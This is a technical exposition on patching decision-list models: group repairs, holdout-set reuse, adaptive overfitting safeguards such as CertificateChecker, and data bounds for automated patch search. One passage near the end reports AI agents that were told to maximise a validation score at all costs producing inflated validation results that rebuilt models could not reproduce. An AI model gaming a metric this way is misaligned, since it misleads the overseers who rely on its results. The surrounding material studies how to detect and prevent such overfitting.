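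2. If the gain is large enough, apply the patch. The result is a new version of the model. Keep all earlier versions.
3. For every identified group and every earlier version, treat the pair as a new proposal. Estimate how much overall loss would fall if the group's members went back to that version.
4. If one of these pairs has a large enough gain, apply it as a repair. This creates another new version, so go back to step 3 and check all groups again, including the one just patched.
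5. When no pair has a large enough gain, publish the current version and return to step 1.

In the example with groups 1 and 2, the second patch produces f2, and step 3 compares it with f0 and f1 on both groups. The original model f0 errs on 30% of every group.

| Group | Earlier version | Error under f2 | Error under the earlier version | Gain from going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | f0 | 17.5% | 30% | −0.050 |
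| Group 1 | f1 | 17.5% | 10% | 0.030 |
| Group 2 | f0 | 13% | 30% | −0.085 |
| Group 2 | f1 | 13% | 22% | −0.045 |

The only repair with a positive gain is sending group 1 back to f1. The operator applies this repair, which produces f3, and repeats the comparison, now checking f3 against f0, f1 and f2. No earlier version is better than f3 on either group, so the operator publishes f3.

The pseudocode in Globus-Harris and colleagues' paper differs from their description in two ways, and an operator who copied it literally would miss this repair. First, when looking for groups to repair, it checks the old model instead of the updated one. Here the old model is f1, under which group 1 still has 10% error, so the check would find no harm. Second, the loop compares only with versions before f1, while the text includes f1 itself, the version that group 1 needs. The proof of the guarantee also requires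 checking the updated model, because its conclusion about the published model relies on the pairs that failed the check.

The printed loop also has two smaller problems. It never checks the group just patched, although repairing an older group can harm it. It can also accept several repairs in one pass but apply only the last, and all of them count towards the limit on accepted patches. Stopping at the first repair that qualifies, or choosing the one with the largest gain, avoids the second problem.

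*Diversified Ensembling* describes a lighter version of the check. For each identified group, the operator records which version has had the lowest error on the group since its own patch, and after every update compares the new model with that version alone. This check can miss a better version from before the group's patch. Suppose a group that makes up 40% of the population had 15% error under f0. Patches for other groups raised this to 30%, and then the group's own patch lowered it to 22%. The lighter check accepts the model with 22% error. The full procedure also compares it with f0, and because going back to f0 has a gain of 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.028, it repairs the group.

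### Pointer decision lists

A repair sends people to an entire earlier version of the model, which may be a long list. Copying that version into the new model could make the new model very large. If each new patch led to a repair that copied the version just before it, the number of stored models would roughly double each time. Starting from one model, ten such rounds would leave 2,047 stored models, only 11 of them distinct.

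Globus-Harris and colleagues avoid the copying by using the structure of the list. Every update adds one entry at the front, so each earlier version is still there as the lower part of the current list. A repair therefore needs only a group test and a pointer to the level where the earlier version begins. They call the result a pointer decision list. In the example with groups 1 and 2, the repaired model f3 has four levels:

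| Level | Test | If the person passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (repair) | Is the person in group 1? | Go to level 1 |
| 2 | Is the person in group 2? | Predict with h2 |
| 1 | Is the person in group 1? | Predict with h1 |
| 0 | None | Predict with f0 |

Anyone who fails a test moves down one level. A person in both groups passes the test at level 3, jumps to level 1, passes again and gets h1's prediction. A person who is only in group 2 fails at level 3, passes at level 2 and gets h2's prediction. A person in neither group fails all three tests and gets f0's prediction.

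Pointers always lead to a lower level, so nobody can get stuck in a loop or face more tests than the list has entries. Each person still gets a prediction from exactly one model. The repair needs little extra storage because the operator already has the test for group 1.

With pointers, the operator can no longer always delete an older patch when a newer one covers the same group. In the table, levels 3 and 1 both test for group 1, but level 3 depends on level 1. If the operator deleted level 1, members of group 1 would fall through to f0, and their error rate would rise from 10% to 30%. The number of groups therefore no longer limits the length of the list, so the limit has to come from the gains.

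### Why the repairs come to an end

The procedure can't continue forever in a cycle where repairing A harms B and repairing B harms A, because every repair must pass the same test as an ordinary patch and lowers overall loss by its gain in the same way.

Patches and repairs therefore share one limit. If the operator knew the population exactly, there could be at most 1/ε of them in total. But the operator has only estimates from the holdout set, and an accepted pair might have a true gain as low as ε/2, so the limit becomes 2/ε. At ε = 0.02, the list can have at most 100 entries, including repairs. If the model starts with 30% error, the limit is 30, because there is less loss to remove.

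The number of extra checks follows from the same limit:

- There are at most 2/ε updates, counting repairs.
- After each one, the operator checks at most 2/ε groups against at most 2/ε earlier versions, which makes 4/ε² pairs.
- The total is at most 2/ε × 4/ε² = 8/ε³ checks.

At ε = 0.02 this comes to a million checks, or 27,000 for a model that starts at 30% error. The checks take little computing because each one only compares two group losses, and with 100 groups and 100 versions the operator needs at most 10,000 losses.

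Extra checks also create more chances for a misleading result on the holdout set, but the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks. If the operator plans for 10,000 outside proposals and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, Globus-Harris and colleagues' bound requires about a third more held-out cases to allow for a million more checks. Zhang and colleagues require either new data or a testing plan fixed in advance for a repair after a failed test. MonotoneFalsifyAndUpdate meets this condition by allowing for all possible repair checks at the start.

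### The guarantee

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every version f that the procedure publishes satisfies the following condition for every identified group g:

L(f, g) ≤ (lowest loss on g under any earlier version) + ε/μ(g).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an identified group g has a higher loss than this. Then some earlier version f′ does better on g by more than ε/μ(g), so sending g back to f′ would have a gain above ε. With a large enough holdout set, the procedure accepts every pair of group and earlier version with a gain that large. But it publishes a version only after every pair has failed the check, so no such f′ exists.

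This argument relies on inferring that harm is small because none was found, which is valid only if the holdout set is large enough. Globus-Harris and colleagues require enough data for every estimated gain to be within ε/4 of the true one. An operator with fewer held-out cases can still run the procedure, but a group's error might rise a lot without triggering a repair. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' release rule requires positive evidence that each group has stayed within its tolerance.

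The slack in the guarantee is ε/μ(g), which for group 1 is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, or five percentage points. The slack does not accumulate across updates, because the comparison is always with the best earlier version. Suppose a patch raises group 1's errors from 40 to 55. Going back would gain only 0.015, which is below ε = 0.02, so the operator makes no repair. Then another patch raises the errors from 55 to 70. The harm is again only 0.015 relative to the previous version, but it is 0.030 relative to the version that made 40 errors, so the operator sends the group back to that version.

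If the operator compared each version only with the one before it, group 1 could lose almost five points at every update. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes this kind of drift, known as "bio-creep", which can occur when developers repeatedly replace a model with one that may be slightly worse. MonotoneFalsifyAndUpdate prevents it for identified groups because the ceiling on a group's error is based on the lowest loss the group has ever had, which can't rise.

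### How much a small group can still lose

Like the shortfall allowed in multi-group learning, the slack is larger for smaller groups. With ε at 0.02, it is 20 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population, 50 points for a group of 4%, and 100 points for a group of 2%, which leaves that group with no protection.

Suppose a group contains 40 of 1,000 people, and the current model is wrong about 24 of them. Someone proposes a model that is wrong about only 4. This removes 20 errors, a gain of exactly 0.02, which meets the threshold, so the operator accepts it and the group's error rate falls from 60% to 10%. Later, a patch for a larger group that contains these 40 people raises their errors from 4 to 23. Returning them to the model accepted earlier would remove 19 errors, a gain of 0.019, which is below the threshold. The operator therefore makes no repair, and the group's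 error rate stays at 57.5%, with 19 of its 20 corrections lost.

If the operator knows the exact gains, later patches can't leave a group of any size with a higher error rate than it had before its own patch. That patch must have lowered the group's error by at least ε/μ(g), and later patches can raise it by at most the same amount. The protection is weaker when gains are estimated from a holdout set. The patch's true gain may have been only ε/2, so the group could end up worse off than before its patch by as much as ε/(2μ(g)). With ε = 0.02, that is 25 percentage points for a group that makes up 4% of the population.

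A smaller ε would protect small groups better. At ε = 0.002, the slack for a group of 4% is 5 points instead of 50. But the number of held-out cases in Globus-Harris and colleagues' bound grows at least in proportion to 1/ε³, so making ε ten times smaller requires at least a thousand times as much data. An operator could also keep ε at 0.02 for new patches and use a lower threshold only for repairs. There could then be more repairs, but they would still end because each would lower overall loss by a minimum amount. The operator would still need enough held-out members of the small group to tell a real increase of a few points in its error from chance.

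## Checking patches on a limited set of held-out data

A few thousand holdout cases are usually enough to estimate the gain from one patch reliably. But an operator who checks hundreds of proposed patches against the same cases will accept some that look good only by luck, and proposers can use the operator's answers to find such patches.

### How a holdout set wears out

Suppose the outcomes are coin tosses, so every model is wrong half the time and no patch has any true gain. The operator has 1,000 holdout cases and accepts a patch if its measured gain is at least 0.0375. A proposer submits a patch that reverses the current model's predictions on 400 of the cases, chosen by an irrelevant rule. On average, this corrects 200 errors and creates 200 new ones. The patch passes only if it corrects at least 38 more errors than it creates, which has about a 3% chance of happening. A proposer who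 tries 50 unrelated patches of this kind has about an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted.

The standard remedy of demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows stops working once proposers learn from the test results. Suppose the operator reports the exact measured gain of every proposal, and one of the features is a meaningless code with 100 values, each shared by ten holdout cases. The proposer submits 100 patches, each reversing the predictions for one code. No measured gain can exceed 0.01, so the operator rejects them all. The proposer then submits one more patch, which reverses the predictions for every code that had a positive measured gain. On average, this patch's measured gain is about 0.12, more than three times the threshold, although its true gain is still zero. The measured gain is also about six standard errors above zero, so the patch would pass even with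 a correction for 101 tests.

Checking successive patches on the same held-out data can lead to adaptive overfitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a holdout estimate is valid only if the model being tested does not depend on the holdout data, and that a proposer creates such a dependence each time they use the result of a check. Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that on ordinary competition leaderboards, which publish every score, the worst-case error of those scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

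If the operator had reported only whether each patch passed, the proposer would have received 100 rejections and no information about which codes to combine.

### CertificateChecker and FalsifyAndUpdate

Globus-Harris and colleagues build their safeguard, CertificateChecker, on this idea. The operator chooses the tolerance ε and a maximum number of submissions U, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gain of the next proposal (g, h) over the current model on the holdout set.
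2. Accept the proposal if this measured gain is at least 3ε/4. Otherwise reject it.
3. Tell the proposer only "accepted" or "rejected".
4. Stop after U submissions, or earlier if the number of acceptances goes above 2/ε.

FalsifyAndUpdate runs this check in a loop and works like MonotoneFalsifyAndUpdate without the repairs. Publishing each new model reveals nothing about the holdout set beyond the check's answers, because anyone who knew those answers and the submissions could rebuild the model.

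The threshold of 3ε/4 allows for an error of ε/4 in either direction. If every measured gain is within ε/4 of the true gain, every accepted patch has a true gain of at least ε/2, and every rejected patch has a true gain below ε. Patches with true gains between those values may be accepted or rejected. With estimates this accurate, the number of acceptances stays within the limit of 2/ε, so the early stop in step 4 happens only if some estimate was off by more than ε/4.

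### Why the estimates hold up

The proof has to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the measured gains are within ε/4 of the true ones.

1. Take one proposal that does not depend on the holdout set. Its measured gain is an average of n numbers, one for each holdout case. The number is zero if the case is outside g, and otherwise it is the loss of f minus the loss of h. Every number lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the probability of an error above ε/4 at no more than 2exp(−nε²/32).
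2. Now let the proposers adapt. Hold fixed everything else they know, such as the training data. Their next proposal then depends only on the answers so far. A history is a string of at most U answers with at most 2/ε acceptances, and Globus-Harris and colleagues count at most U^(2/ε) such strings. Each leads to at most U proposals. So at most U^(2/ε + 1) different proposals could ever come up, and the holdout data play no part in determining what they are.
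3. The probability that any of these proposals has a bad estimate is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (a union bound). Requiring that sum to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ 32 × [(2/ε + 1) ln U + ln(2/δ)] / ε².

For 1,000 submissions and ε = 0.05, the count in step 2 is 10^123. The data can still cover so many possibilities because the error probability in step 1 shrinks exponentially as n grows, so n only needs to grow with the logarithm of the count. Raising the limit from 1,000 submissions to a million roughly doubles the number of records needed. Without the cap on acceptances, every pattern of answers would be possible. There would then be 2^U histories, and the data requirement would grow in proportion to U.

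The formula doesn't depend on the complexity of g and h, because even a group function with a billion parameters produces one average over n cases. Complex models overfit their training data, but proposers never see the holdout cases, so they can't train on them. The formula would fail if the operator searched the holdout set for the best patch, because every candidate would then count as a proposal.

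### What the bound demands

The theorem as Globus-Harris and colleagues print it requires n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ′)/ε³ and guarantees success with probability 1 − δ. In the proof, δ′ is the tiny failure probability allotted to a single proposal. With 1,000 submissions and ε = δ = 0.05, using that value would require about 150 million records. The sensible reading replaces δ′ with δ, which gives 5.5 million. The formula derived above gives 3.7 million.

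The table shows the requirement for δ = 0.05 at several tolerances. The second and third columns come from applying step 1 and a union bound to proposals that do not depend on the answers.

| ε | One proposal, fixed in advance | 1,000 proposals, fixed in advance | 1,000 adaptive proposals, from the proof | 1,000 adaptive proposals, printed bound with δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 295,000 | 848,000 | 56 million | 86 million |
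| 0.05 | 47,000 | 136,000 | 3.7 million | 5.5 million |
| 0.10 | 12,000 | 34,000 | 476,000 | 689,000 |
| 0.24 | 2,000 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 50,000 |

Most of the data requirement comes from adaptivity. At ε = 0.05, checking 1,000 fixed proposals takes about three times as many records as checking one, and letting the proposers adapt multiplies that number by 27.

Few operators have this much labelled data to set aside. In their trial on New York employment records, Globus-Harris and colleagues held out 20% of 196,966 records, or about 39,000. For 1,000 submissions, the smallest ε possible with that many records is about 0.26 under the printed bound and about 0.24 under the recomputed one. At ε = 0.24, CertificateChecker accepts only patches with a measured gain of at least 0.18, or a net reduction in errors equal to 18% of the whole population. The largest gain on the student team's list of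 patches was 0.059, so the operator would have rejected every patch on it.

The theorem shows which safeguards matter and how the data requirement grows, but its numerical guarantee is too weak to use at ordinary data sizes. This is partly because the bound is based on the worst case at each step. For example, it allows for 2/ε acceptances, enough to take a model from 100% error to zero. At ε = 0.05 that is 40 acceptances, but a model that starts at 30% error can have at most 12. Using 12 instead cuts the requirement from 3.7 million records to 1.2 million. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose, because it allows for the possibility that any patch could change the outcome for everyone.

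### Adding noise to the answers

The operator can also hide the details of the holdout set by adding random noise to the threshold and to each measured gain before comparing them. With enough noise, changing any single holdout record barely affects the probability of any sequence of answers, a property called differential privacy. The proposer then can't use the answers to fit a patch to the quirks of particular records.

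Dwork and colleagues use noise this way in a procedure called Thresholdout. An analyst submits a quantity computed on the training data, which the procedure compares with the same quantity on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets a noisy version of the holdout value. Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. The paper also describes SparseValidate, a version without noise that relies on counting histories, as CertificateChecker does.

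Noise reduces the data requirement because the information leaked through acceptances adds up more slowly. In the counting proof, the logarithm of the number of histories grows in proportion to the number of acceptances. *Shaky Prepend* proves that when noise is added to patching, the privacy loss grows only with the square root of that number, and rejections add very little. Since there may be about 2/ε acceptances, Globus-Harris and colleagues, who left noise out to keep their exposition simple, put the reduction at a factor of √(1/ε), so the requirement grows as 1/ε^2.5 instead of 1/ε³. At ε = 0.05 the factor is about 4.5, ignoring differences in the constants.

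The excess error in *Shaky Prepend* shrinks as n^(−2/5), compared with n^(−1/3) for Prepend. With n = 39,000 records, these expressions are about 0.015 and 0.029, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, noise can push a good patch below the threshold or a bad one above it.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a scoring rule for competitions, uses no noise. It publishes a new score, rounded, only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The best score can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so the proof again works by counting histories, and the error after k submissions is of order (log k/n)^(1/3). A later version, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to improve this bound. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2), even if the submissions do not depend on earlier scores.

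### Recent work on reusing test data

In 2026 several groups returned to this problem because AI systems that improve themselves test thousands of changes on the same benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a procedure that also reveals only its decisions and counts possible histories, but uses a more sensitive test. The test uses only the cases that exactly one of the two versions gets right, and calculates how often fair coin flips would favour the new version at least as strongly. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is about √(2dΛ/n), where d is the share of such cases in the population and Λ grows with the number of possible histories.

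This makes a big difference for patches, which usually change few predictions. For example, the thousandth patch proposed on 39,000 records, after ten acceptances and with a 5% error level for the whole run, needs a true gain of about two percentage points if it changes the outcome for 10% of people. CertificateChecker would need 24 points to be sure of accepting it. However, REUSE guarantees only that accepted changes are real improvements. Protecting identified groups also requires that no rejected repair had a large gain, but Sun and colleagues' result on detection covers only comparisons fixed in advance.

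Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that proposed changes to a forest-cover classifier over 200 rounds, all evaluated on the same 2,000 cases. A rule that accepted the best-scoring change in each round made 75 false acceptances in 30 runs, about 19% of all its acceptances, while REUSE made none. Accuracy improved by almost the same amount under both, 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points, so the false acceptances did little lasting damage in this experiment. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a class of threshold rules, the threshold has to rise with the number of possible histories. If it is too low, a proposer that sees only the decisions can eventually force a false acceptance.

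Severe overfitting seems to be rarer in practice than the worst case suggests. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), accuracy fell by 3–15% and 11–14% on new test sets for two heavily reused image benchmarks, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found little overfitting when AI agents developed models for eight datasets using ordinary validation scores. When they told the agents only whether each model beat the best one so far, the final models were as good or slightly better on all eight datasets.

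Reusing a holdout set exaggerates improvement more when the set is small. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had a language model rewrite a prompt for six kinds of task and kept each version that scored higher on a small, reused set. With ten test items per task, the measured improvement exceeded the true one by 6.8 percentage points if the model could see those items and by 4.6 points if it could not. With 40 items per task, the excess was about one point in both cases, too small to distinguish from zero.

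### Choices for an operator

The acceptance threshold has to balance false acceptances against missed improvements. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations, a threshold high enough for a formal guarantee was 10 to 20 standard errors, and with 100 new test items per category, only one change passed it in 18,000 runs. A threshold of two standard errors worked much better there, and average performance fell noticeably in at most 5% of runs. But those simulations drew new test items for every decision. On a reused holdout set, more than 20 in every 1,000 useless patches would clear two standard errors by luck, so the threshold should rise with the expected number of submissions.

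Operators should reveal as little as they can about the holdout results. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) warns that showing proposers failed cases or summaries of common errors can bias later results on the same data, and recommends a stricter threshold to compensate. In their class trial, Globus-Harris and colleagues reported holdout errors for every proposal, accepted or not. The trial's smallest gains, such as the 0.02 points from the student team's last patch, are therefore somewhat doubtful.

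A bounty that pays in proportion to the measured gain also reveals that gain to the proposer. The operator can instead calculate payments on separate data, or round them. If payments are rounded to ten levels, each acceptance has ten possible outcomes instead of one, and the number of records required at ε = 0.05 rises from 3.7 million to about 4.9 million.

Limiting acceptances saves more data than limiting submissions. In the same example, cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 lowers the data requirement to about 2.5 million, while keeping 1,000 submissions but stopping after ten acceptances lowers it to about 1 million. People can easily evade per-person limits by opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder needs data in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. CertificateChecker avoids this problem because it counts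 everyone's submissions in a single history.

An operator who keeps receiving labelled cases can replace the holdout set periodically. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the strictest version, which draws a new sample for each candidate once that candidate is fixed. For 1,000 proposals at ε = 0.05, each sample would need 136,000 records. Hamm and Zhang suggest replacing the set after a certain number of acceptances. If the operator replaces it after every acceptance, proposers receive only rejections while a set is in use, so they have nothing to adapt to. Each set then needs about 183,000 records. Over 40 acceptances, the total would be larger than for a single reused set, but the operator needs each new set only after a patch has passed.

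Whatever the safeguard, the operator should keep a final test set that is never used to decide whether to accept a patch. Hamm and Zhang use separate data for proposing patches, deciding whether to accept them and reporting the final results. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) likewise calculates separate sizes for the validation and final evaluation sets. The final set can be much smaller because the operator uses it only once. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 records are enough to estimate overall error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. To estimate the error of 20 groups to within three points each, the operator needs about 3,700 members of every group.

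The clearest sign of overfitting is a fall in error on the holdout set that does not appear on new data. A cluster of accepted patches just above the threshold is also suspicious, since useless patches that pass by luck usually pass narrowly. An operator can also ask someone to rebuild a patch from only a short description and the training data, then check whether it reproduces the holdout result. Bertran and colleagues tried this after giving AI agents full access to the validation cases and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. The rebuilt models failed to reproduce the validation result at every one of these 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

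## Searching for patches automatically, and how much data that takes

A program can search for patches, so an operator doesn't have to wait for people to propose them. The operator chooses a class of groups G and a class of models H in advance. The program searches these classes for the pair (g, h) with the largest gain, applies that patch, and searches again from the patched model, so patching becomes a way of training a model.

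The program measures the gains on a set of labelled records. There are usually too many pairs of group and model to try them all. Suppose each group is defined by 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which must be "yes", must be "no", or can be either. There are then 3^20 possible groups, about 3.5 billion, and each needs its own search for the best model.

### A classifier that can defer

Globus-Harris and colleagues describe two ways to search, both for yes-or-no predictions with the error rate as the loss. One of them combines g and h into a single classifier p with three possible outputs: 0, 1 and "defer". The group consists of everyone for whom p does not defer, and h makes the same predictions as p for those people. The program trains p to minimise the following costs:

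- 0 if p defers or makes the same prediction as f
- −1 if p is right and f is wrong
- 1 if p is wrong and f is right

Here are four example records:

| Record | True label | f predicts | Output of p | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | defer | 0 |

The total cost is −1, or −1/4 per record. The group consists of records 1, 2 and 3, so its weight is 3/4. On these records, f makes two errors and h makes one. The gain is therefore 3/4 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/4, the negative of the average cost.

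On any set of records, the classifier with the lowest total cost gives the patch with the largest gain. The cost for each record in the group is h's error minus f's error on that record. The sum of these costs divided by the total number of records is μ(g) × (L(h, g) − L(f, g)), which is the negative of the gain.

The proof assumes that the program finds the exact minimum. In practice, Globus-Harris and colleagues train one regression model to estimate the cost of predicting 0 and another to estimate the cost of predicting 1. The classifier makes the prediction with the lower estimated cost, or defers if neither estimate is below zero. This heuristic is reasonable but can miss the best patch.

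The group is also partly undefined, because agreeing with f adds the same gain as deferring. Two classifiers with the same gain could therefore define groups covering 5% and 60% of the population. The group's size matters later, because a repair protects the group as a whole and allows more slack for a smaller group.

### Alternating between the group and the model

If the operator wants groups from one particular class and models from another, Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest improving g and h in turn:

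1. Fix g and train h on the members of g, minimising its error there.
2. Fix h and keep only the records where h and f disagree on the prediction. Label a record 1 if h is right and 0 if f is right, and train g to predict these labels.
3. Repeat until the gain rises by less than a set amount.

Step 2 works because records on which f and h agree don't affect the gain. Among the records on which they disagree, g should include as many as possible where h is right and as few as possible where f is right. Both steps are ordinary classification problems, so any standard training program can attempt them. The gain lies between −1 and 1, so if each repetition must raise it by at least ε, there are at most 2/ε repetitions.

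Alternating search can stop too early, however. Suppose there are two groups and two models, with these gains:

| Group | Gain with h1 | Gain with h2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.100 |

A search that starts with group A chooses h1, the better model for A. A is also the better group for h1, so the search stops there, with a gain of 0.015. If the tolerance is 0.02, the operator would conclude that no patch is worth making, although (B, h2) has a gain of 0.1 and a search starting from B would have found it. Running the search from many starting points makes such misses less likely but doesn't rule them out.

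### Why the joint search can be hard

In October 2026, Okoroafor proved that finding the best pair of group and model can be NP-hard even when finding each one separately is easy. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-hard problems. The proof uses Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides.

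Okoroafor's proof concerns a slightly more general search, but the same idea works for the gain. Suppose f predicts 0 for every record and every true label is 1. A record then adds to the gain only if it belongs to g and h predicts 1 for it. Let each group and each model correspond to a way of dividing the network into left and right, and create two kinds of record:

- For each link between points u and v, there are two records. One counts if g puts u on the left and h puts v on the right. The other counts if g puts u on the right and h puts v on the left.
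- For each point, there are many records that count only if g and h put that point on the same side.

There are so many records for points that the best pair must have g and h divide the points the same way. For such a pair, only links between the two sides add to the count, one record each. Finding the pair with the largest gain therefore solves Max-Cut. But if either g or h is fixed, the program can choose the other quickly by deciding each point's side separately.

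In this construction, alternating search keeps the division it starts with, because once h copies g, moving a point in only one of them loses more records than it could add. The classifier that can defer doesn't avoid the problem, because if its class contains one classifier for every pair in G × H, minimising its cost is the same joint search.

This is a worst-case result. With only 100 groups, the program can train a model for each and compare the gains. The search becomes hard when there are too many groups to list, and a failed search is then weak evidence that no good patch exists.

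### How much data the list methods need

A search can also find a pair that looks good only by luck. The holdout bound for outside proposals doesn't cover this case. A search needs enough data to estimate every pair's gain at once, which is possible only if the classes are limited.

The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries in a plane it is 3, because some sets of three points allow all eight labelings but no set of four points allows all sixteen. Let d be the VC dimension of G plus that of H. For one fixed model f, about d/ε² records are enough to estimate every pair's gain to within a small fraction of ε.

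After the first patch, though, f depends on the records used to find that patch. TrainByOpt, the training algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues, therefore uses a new batch of records for each round. It applies the best pair if the measured gain passes CertificateChecker's threshold of 3ε/4 and otherwise stops. It again applies at most 2/ε patches, so it needs about d/ε³ records in total. The resulting list is ε-optimal for the chosen pairs, provided the program finds the best pair every time.

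Suppose d is 20 and ε is 0.05. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each batch has 20/0.05² = 8,000 records, and the total for the largest possible number of rounds is 20/0.05³ = 160,000. An operator who collects batches as needed and finds only four patches would use five batches, or about 40,000 records.

Tosh and Hsu's version of the list, Prepend, also needs about d/ε³ records but uses the same ones in every round. Because the records are reused, the analysis has to cover every list that the program might have built. A list with about 1/ε entries has a complexity of about d/ε, and dividing this by ε² gives the number of records needed, about d/ε³. Prepend also assumes an exact search.

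Prepend has a better bound on the data it needs when there are fewer than about 1/ε groups. A plain list never needs more entries than there are groups, so Tosh and Hsu also prove a bound that grows with the number of groups divided by ε². This bound doesn't apply to lists with repairs, which can have more entries than groups.

The program in *Shaky Prepend* (March 2026) also outputs a list. It goes through the pairs in a fixed order and applies the first one that passes a noisy threshold, so it doesn't need to find the best pair, but it may have to test all of them. With n records, the noise reduces the excess error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), but this result covers only finite classes.

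How much the noise helps depends on the number of pairs. Let Λ be the natural logarithm of that number. Ignoring constants and powers of log n, the bound for *Shaky Prepend* requires about Λ^1.5/ε^2.5 records, compared with Λ/ε³ for Prepend. For 20 groups and 100 models with ε at 0.05, that is about 37,000 records for *Shaky Prepend* and 61,000 for Prepend. The advantage disappears when Λ reaches 1/ε, or about 500 million pairs at this tolerance.

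### Reaching the best possible rate

Tosh and Hsu also give a method whose error shrinks as n^(−1/2), the usual rate for training on a single group. It uses the sleeping experts approach that Blum and Lykouris applied to groups, with one "expert" for every pair (g, h). Each expert is awake only for records in g, and for those it predicts what h predicts. The program goes through the training records one at a time, predicts using a weighted mixture of the awake experts, and adjusts the weights according to the experts' losses.

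The final model stores the weights from every step. For each new person, it picks one of these steps at random and then picks an awake expert according to that step's weights, so the same patient could receive different predictions on two visits. The program must also keep a weight for every pair of group and model, which comes to 350 billion weights for the 3.5 billion groups above and 100 models. Training one model per group beforehand reduces this to one weight per group, which is still 3.5 billion.

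The improvement looks smaller when the full formulas, including constants, are used. Suppose there are 20 groups, each at least 10% of the population, and 100 models, and the operator wants every group's error to be within five percentage points of its best model's, with 95% confidence. Prepend's general bound requires about 456 billion records, and the bound for sleeping experts requires about 320 million. But Prepend's bound for small numbers of groups requires only about 420 million. All of these amounts are impractical, but they show that the simple list is almost as data-efficient when there are few groups.

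Okoroafor keeps the better rate without storing a weight for every pair, and the classes can be infinite as long as d is finite. The algorithm goes through the training records as follows:

1. Before looking at a record, draw many pairs. To draw each one, give the earlier records random extra weights and search for the pair that would have improved most on the earlier predictions.
2. Among the drawn pairs whose group contains the record, choose one at random and use its model's prediction.
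3. Look at the true label and score every pair by how much it would have improved on this prediction.

On any record, the expected loss of this prediction equals the average loss of the drawn pairs that apply to that record, so the drawn pairs have no advantage over the algorithm on average. Because the drawn pairs also do almost as well as the best single pair in hindsight, no pair can beat the algorithm by much. Averaging the predictors from all the steps gives an ε-optimal model with about d/ε² records. The output is random, but Okoroafor shows how to make it deterministic if the inputs can be put in order.

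In the example with d = 20 and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is 8,000 records, compared with 160,000 for TrainByOpt. But the algorithm needs n(n + 1) joint searches, about 64 million for 8,000 records, while TrainByOpt needs about 40. Any of these searches may be NP-hard, and the guarantee holds only if the search errors are tiny, equivalent to about one record.

The figure of 8,000 also leaves out large logarithmic factors. The error bound in the proof contains log²(2n), which becomes log⁴(2n) when the bound is converted into a number of records. At n = 8,000 this factor is almost 9,000, far more than the twentyfold saving. The theorem shows that the data requirement grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it gives no reason to expect good results from 8,000 records.

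Okoroafor also proves that no method can improve on d/ε² by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited computing power. This lower bound applies to the error rate, with ε at most 0.001, and requires three things of the classes: G must include the whole population, the complement of every group in G must also be in G, and H must contain some model together with its exact opposite. The proof has two parts:

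- Since the whole population is a group, the method must do nearly as well as the best single model in H. A classical result says that this takes a number of records proportional to the VC dimension of H divided by ε².
- Take a model h and its opposite. For each group g, consider the rule that uses h inside g and the opposite outside. The method is nearly as good as this rule on g and on its complement, so its overall error exceeds the rule's by at most 2ε. These rules together have the same VC dimension as G, so the classical result applies again.

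Some such conditions are necessary. If H contains only one model, using it for everyone is optimal and takes no data. The constant in the proof is so small that, with d = 20 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives a minimum of fewer than two records. The formula therefore shows how the data requirement grows but doesn't give a useful minimum.

Joint searches are unnecessary if each person belongs to at most k groups and the program can list them. The groups' shares of the population then add up to at most k, so at most k/ε groups have a share of ε or more. Smaller groups satisfy the guarantee automatically. Okoroafor's algorithm finds the larger groups by sampling people, trains one model for each, and combines the models as sleeping experts. If groups are defined by any combination of five attributes, each person belongs to 32 groups, even if one attribute is a postcode with thousands of values.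 At ε = 0.05, the algorithm then needs at most 1,280 ordinary training runs.

### When every group has a perfect model

Much less data is enough if, for every group, some model in H makes no errors on that group, even if the model differs from group to group. The program can then reject a model as soon as it makes one mistake on the group. A model that is wrong for 5% of the population has a 0.6% chance of making no mistakes on 100 random records. Telling a 30% error rate from a 35% one takes far more data.

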